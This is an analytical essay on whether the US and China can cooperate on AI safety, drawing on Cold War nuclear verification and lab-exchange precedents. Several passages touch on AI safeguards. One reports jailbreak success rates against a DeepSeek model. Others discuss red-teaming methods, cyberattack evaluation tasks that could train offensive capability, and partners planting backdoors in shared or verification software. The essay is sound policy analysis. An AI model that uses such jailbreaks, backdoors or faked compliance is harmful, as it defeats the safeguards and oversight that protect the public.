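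In their *Foreign Affairs* article *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) apply the precedent to civilian AI, citing the information that American scientists gave the Soviet Union about preventing unauthorised nuclear use. They argue that Americans have a direct interest in the safety of Chinese models because people anywhere in the world can use them to cause harm. As evidence they cite US government tests of R1-0528, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. When testers used standard jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safety controls, it gave harmful responses 94 percent of the time, versus 8 percent for comparable American systems.

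Their rule is that the two countries should discuss how to look for dangers but not what they find. For example, American and Chinese experts could compare ways of organising red teams, including the use of one language model to probe another, without revealing the prompts that worked. They could also discuss experiments that measure whether an AI model helps people with laboratory work. Such an experiment might give volunteers of varying skill a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, and compare those who have AI help with those who use only published literature. The two sides would discuss laboratory security and the choice of task, but not how to get the most help from the model.

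Knight and Singer draw a similar line for safeguards. They would allow discussion of filters and usage restrictions that work from outside a model, but not of anything that requires access to its inner workings. This resembles the difference between a simple switch and a lock built into the warhead. The line between methods and findings is less secure, because a better way of organising a red team can help a rival more than any single flaw the team discovers. Bessent's suggestion that the two governments exchange best practices for testing models would raise this problem immediately.

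### The dual-use objection

A year before Knight and Singer's article, Elmgren drew a more cautious conclusion from the same precedent. In a RAND commentary, he accepts that the United States may again have an interest in making a competitor safer. But he argues that much of AI safety technology is dual use, so sharing it could also help China build more capable systems. He gives three examples, each with a different danger.

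Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. A developer can use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests or follow Communist Party ideology. The example clearly shows that a safety method can be used for whatever goals a developer has, but it is a less convincing reason for secrecy, because the method is public and Chinese companies already use it.

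A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks is more worrying, because a developer who obtains the tasks could use them to train a model to give that help.

The last example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network are doing. Researchers pursue it mainly to check whether a model is safe, but in a few cases their findings have led to more efficient designs. Efficiency matters a great deal to Chinese developers because American export controls make it hard for them to buy advanced chips. An American scientist could share such a finding in good faith without knowing that it would later lead to a more efficient design.

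Elmgren adds a version of Feaver's objection, comparing safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which can let people drive faster and more dangerously. If Chinese systems became easier to control, the military might use them in roles for which they were still too unreliable, and a failure could start a crisis.

Elmgren also considers the argument that secrecy may only delay Chinese researchers, who are highly skilled and will probably make most of the same discoveries sooner or later. He grants that there is some truth in this, but replies that even a few months' lead could be valuable, especially if AI progress speeds up. This reply is reasonable for a new discovery that would give the United States such a lead, but not for methods that Chinese laboratories already have. Delay also has a downside if unsafe Chinese models can harm Americans in the meantime.

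Elmgren concludes that non-technical topics are safer to discuss. He suggests risk management, which warning signs should count as red lines, and how to run a safety institute. He also thinks the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when he wrote required it in some form. In September, the two governments announced a communication channel for incidents, which is close to what he recommended.

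Elmgren hopes such contact will build relationships the two countries can draw on later, and he cites the PAL cases as evidence. But if Ding is right, sharing complex technology depends on trust that scientists build through technical work. Officials who spend years comparing reporting rules may get to know each other well without learning how to discuss a model's design safely. Elmgren's plan avoids the dual-use problem for now, but it may not prepare the two countries for the technical cooperation he wants to keep possible.

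### Three kinds of AI safety work

Ding's theory suggests judging any safety technology by how much tacit knowledge it requires and how closely it is integrated with the system it protects. The following examples apply these criteria to AI, which extends his theory and is not one of his findings.

A common format for incident reports passes both tests easily. It might cover which model was involved, what happened, who was harmed and what the developer did about it. Two governments could agree on such a form without their engineers meeting, and using it requires no access to a model. A completed report is more sensitive, because it may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed.

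Evaluations for dangerous capabilities fall in between. The tasks and scoring rules can be written down, and outsiders can often run them through the interface customers use. But finding everything a model can do takes practice, and an inexperienced team may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. The most thorough tests also require the developer to switch off some safeguards. By Ding's reasoning, two countries could exchange simple evaluations now but would need a record of working together before sharing the most demanding ones.

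A training method does worst on both counts. A paper can explain the idea, as McNaughton's speech explained PALs, but making it work depends on many small decisions about data, raters and settings that engineers learn by trial and error. The method also shapes the model, so an engineer who helps a foreign laboratory apply it will learn a good deal about how that laboratory builds its systems, and will probably reveal a good deal about how their own side does.

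Elmgren's objection shows a gap in Ding's tests, which measure how hard a technology is to transfer and how much the transfer would expose, but not what the recipient could do with it. This mattered less for PALs, because knowing how to lock a bomb does not help anyone build a more powerful one. By contrast, a set of cyberattack tasks can fit in a single file and be handed over without any trust between scientists, but the recipient could start training a model on it the same day.

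## Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories

People who want American and Chinese scientists to work together on AI safety look to lab-to-lab exchanges because these involved joint research, unlike the Pugwash meetings and the briefings on weapon locks. American nuclear weapons laboratories did technical work with their Soviet and later Russian counterparts from 1988, and with their Chinese counterparts in the 1990s, with the approval of both governments in each case.

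### Measuring the same explosion

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1988 the treaty was still not in force, largely because the US government doubted that it could tell how big a Soviet test had been. Analysts estimated a test's size from the tremor recorded by distant seismometers. But the same explosion produces a stronger tremor in some kinds of rock than in others, so a formula that worked for tests in Nevada could give wrong estimates for tests in Kazakhstan. To correct the formula, they needed a more direct measurement from instruments close to the bomb, which required the host country's permission.

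On 30 May 1988 the two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to hold a Joint Verification Experiment. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own test site, where teams from both would measure its size with their own monitoring equipment and compare methods. The first explosion took place in Nevada and the second four weeks later at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

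Both teams had to be present because neither government would rely on a figure that came only from the other's instruments. Each side took its own reading and could see how far the other's differed. Because a test was held in each country, both governments also opened a secret site. The comparison allowed them to agree on rules for checking the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

This experiment is the best Cold War evidence that rivals can do safety research together, but its question was narrow. The two governments had settled the limit in 1974, and the scientists only had to show how well they could measure against it. The experiment also came late in the Cold War, and the weapons laboratories had no comparable contact during the most hostile decades. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, wrote thirty years later that nobody would have believed the experiment possible a year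 earlier.

### Guarding Russian warheads

The closest cooperation began after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, when Russia's weapons institutes were short of money and US officials feared that warheads or plutonium might go missing. In December 1994 the two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran until the mid-2000s. Scientists used the agreement to work on ways to dismantle warheads safely and secure the buildings that held them.

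One project, TOBOS, was a Russian system for automatically tracking the location and condition of warheads at several sites. It connected to the warheads, so an American engineer who helped with it could easily have given away a secret or learned one. Participants later said that a Russian engineer would describe an approach, and an American who knew that it would not work would say so, without explaining what the Americans had done instead. This saved the Russians time and didn't require anyone to hand over a design or a code. Even a "no" reveals some information, however, and participants said they could judge how much to say because they already knew one another well. Their experience fits Ding's argument that sharing complex technology depends on earlier joint work.

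The scientists also looked for a way to prove that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing anything else about it. Radiation readings can confirm what is inside, but they also reveal its mass and composition, and Russian law kept some of that information secret. At Los Alamos in 2000, the scientists demonstrated an "information barrier", a device that sits between the detector and the inspector. It shows only a yes or no to a question both sides have agreed on, such as whether the plutonium is weapons-grade. It keeps no permanent record and shuts down if it detects tampering.

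No arms agreement has used the device. Mayhew (2021), in *Back to the Future*, argues that verification technology often takes longer to develop than political will lasts. His example is a plan by the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency to put surplus weapons material under inspection. The plan ended in 2002, and the scientists did not have a prototype that satisfied both countries' security officials until 2010. Mayhew concludes that technical work should start before a treaty is in sight. Scientists who start that early risk building a sound device for an agreement that is never reached.

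### The programme with China

Contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists grew out of personal invitations, many from Yang Fujia, a Fudan University physicist close to China's bomb designers. In June 1990 a party of five went to the Lop Nur test site at his invitation. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had weapons credentials but were connected with American intelligence. According to Yanliang Pan, who has written a history of US–China nuclear cooperation, what visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

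In 1994 Hecker set out to turn these visits into a formal programme. Chinese weapons scientists toured the American laboratories that February and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for access to Lop Nur, but the Energy Department refused. Hecker went to Shanghai and Beijing in March. He and his colleagues concluded that China relied more on careful handling than on warhead design to prevent accidents. In July the State Department approved contact between the laboratories.

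In October Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, Sichuan, home of the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. He found his hosts candid, but learned much later that the academy had carried out a nuclear test that same week.

He wanted to begin with basic science, build trust and work up to warhead safety. The State Department limited the programme to preventing proliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997.

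The main event was a week-long demonstration in June 1998 at a civilian institute in Beijing. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and a barcode system, and the Chinese supplied the building, the fencing and instruments for measuring nuclear material. Together they showed Chinese officials how the parts could work as one security system. Hecker regrets losing his ties with the weapons designers because of the restrictions. A former head of the Mianyang academy later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on such matters.

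China also limited the exchanges. In 1996 Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, proposed a joint experiment to improve the seismic monitoring of nuclear tests. The Chinese institute declined, fearing that outsiders could use the data to work out the size of past Chinese tests. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union had each accepted a similar risk, in return for the other doing the same and for a treaty they both wanted.

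### The Cox Report

The inquiry that ended the programme began in 1998, when a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox investigated whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had helped China improve its rockets while using them to launch satellites. The committee then widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for American submarine-launched missiles.

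The Cox Report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In the uproar that followed, the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah then reviewed the evidence. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to improve its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked for a separate study of scientific contacts with China, noting that they might benefit safety.

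The joint projects could not have caused the leak, because the informant came forward two years before they began. Earlier visits could have contributed, but the public evidence does not show where the information came from. The supervision that Hecker found stifling may well have kept secrets from leaking, but it did not protect the programme from a scandal that began elsewhere.

American officials and members of Congress then discouraged contact, and Beijing cut off the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. When Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, the general in charge of China's weapons research wanted a letter saying that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". Chinese weapons scientists were aggrieved too, because even some of their relatives now believed the scientists had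 copied American work.

The laboratories resumed work with Chinese civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Meanwhile, Hecker found that China's weapons scientists have been working with their Russian counterparts since the early 1990s.

### What China learned

Hecker believes China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in the details of particular weapons. Its scientists studied how the Americans trained young researchers, tested computer codes against experiments and tied weapons work to basic science. When the exchanges stopped, China built up its laboratories anyway, and the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

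A sceptic could draw the opposite lesson from the same account. Hecker says that information about a weapon soon goes out of date, but knowing how to run a laboratory can last forever. He describes the Mianyang academy today as a modern, American-style scientific institution. If contact helped it become one, that may have done more harm than the loss of a blueprint. But much of the learning came from study at American universities and from scientists who returned to China, so it would have continued without the supervised programme. Hecker helped create that programme, so he is also defending his own record.

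The House Select Committee on China revived the espionage charge in December 2025 in *Containment Breach*, a report issued with the House intelligence committee. Investigators counted about 4,350 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Energy Department support and involved Chinese partners. About half had partners in what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base, which includes the Mianyang academy but also universities that a defence agency helps to run. The committee cites the Cox Report as an early warning that the department failed to heed.

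The figures show how common collaboration is but not how much of it did harm, since anyone can read a published paper. The committee is more persuasive about oversight. It found that the department does not monitor grants after awarding them, so nobody may notice if a researcher later takes on a risky partner. This was much less of a problem in the laboratory programme of the 1990s, where officials approved the topics in advance.

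Hecker replies that the report sounds alarmingly like Cox's and ignores how far China has already risen. He would protect the technologies in which the United States still leads, but thinks it should focus on advancing faster than China rather than slowing China down. His reply concerns strategy and largely does not address the committee's complaints about monitoring.

A bill attached to the report would deny federal science funding to researchers who collaborate with institutions that a foreign adversary controls and that pose a security risk. Under such a law, an American scientist could lose that funding by joining an AI safety project with a Chinese university that meets both criteria.

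### Which AI research rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite the Joint Verification Experiment as a case of rivals managing a dangerous technology together. They point out that academics already collaborate: in 2017 China became the most frequent foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. For any new project, they name four risks:

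- The research could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival more than it helps one's own side.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid that a study of AI cyberattacks would have to examine.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They apply these tests to four kinds of work and find two comparatively suitable. One is writing common protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident, because this mostly organizes existing knowledge. The other is research on verification, because checking a claim a developer has already made need not reveal anything new about the system. They are more wary of shared computing infrastructure, which a partner could misuse, and of evaluations, which can involve techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

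Even verification work carries risks. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how its owners guard it, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification tools and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Their ranking compares only the risks of cooperation, so the areas it lists as safest may not be those where cooperation would do the most good.

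Companies have begun to build such tools. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that works on verification, argues for more of this research in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The firm stands to benefit if the field grows. It gives examples of what a government might want to check, such as whether a set of chips is only running finished models and not training new ones. Its pilot system uses devices that copy the traffic between machines, so that a checker can repeat some of the computation and see whether the results match.

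Amodo names two nuclear precedents, the Joint Verification Experiment and Project Vela. Vela was an American programme to improve the detection of nuclear tests, so it is a precedent for AI research that each country could do on its own.

### Three inspections or seven

Better instruments do not always produce an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

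Both figures came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying the inspections would allow, not from scientists' calculations. The negotiators had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

Daley expects similar disputes over AI. He imagines an agreement requiring both countries to declare any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. Each side, fearing espionage, would limit what inspectors could see, which would leave doubts about cheating. Opponents at home would then demand closer inspection, reviving the fear of espionage. Better analysis might make this worse, since software that can detect a secret training run can also reveal a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking data.

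The 1988 experiment succeeded under easier conditions. By then the two governments had agreed on a limit and wanted the treaty to work. Measurements could narrow their uncertainty, and they were willing to accept what remained. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a limit for AI. Daley adds that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have little reason to accept any monitoring.

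He still favours joint testing before positions harden. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is developing too fast for a project of that length, so he proposes short rounds of testing that begin with parallel or unofficial exercises.

### A jointly measured training run

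A close AI counterpart to the 1988 experiment would be a training run that both countries measure. They could train a small model whose design is already public, once in an American data centre and once in a Chinese one. At each site, both teams would use their own equipment to estimate the computation used, then compare their estimates with the host's records. Using both countries' chips would matter, as using two test sites did in 1988, because a method that works on one kind of hardware may give wrong answers on another. The teams could also record what else their instruments had revealed.

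Such an experiment would show how accurately each side could measure a training run it knew about, but it would not help either side find a hidden one. Computing power is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. As Daley notes, some models gain new abilities when they use more computation to answer a question, without further training. The 1974 treaty, by contrast, limited the size of explosions, which is what the scientists measured.

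Private companies own most of the computing power in American AI, but a first experiment would not need their largest machines. Amodo's pilot runs on a single rack of chips, and a university or government laboratory could provide something similar. Developers would have to take part later, when the methods were ready for the data centres where they train their best models.

According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Letting Chinese engineers attach equipment to the developers' machines would be a much bigger step.

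The cases of Loral and Hughes, two companies in the Cox inquiry, are a discouraging precedent. Both were launching civilian satellites, but investigators said Loral's help had made Chinese rockets, and by extension Chinese missiles, more reliable. Loral later paid $14 million to settle the case, and Hughes was fined $32 million. Before sending engineers to China, an AI company would have good reason to ask the government to approve in writing what they could discuss.
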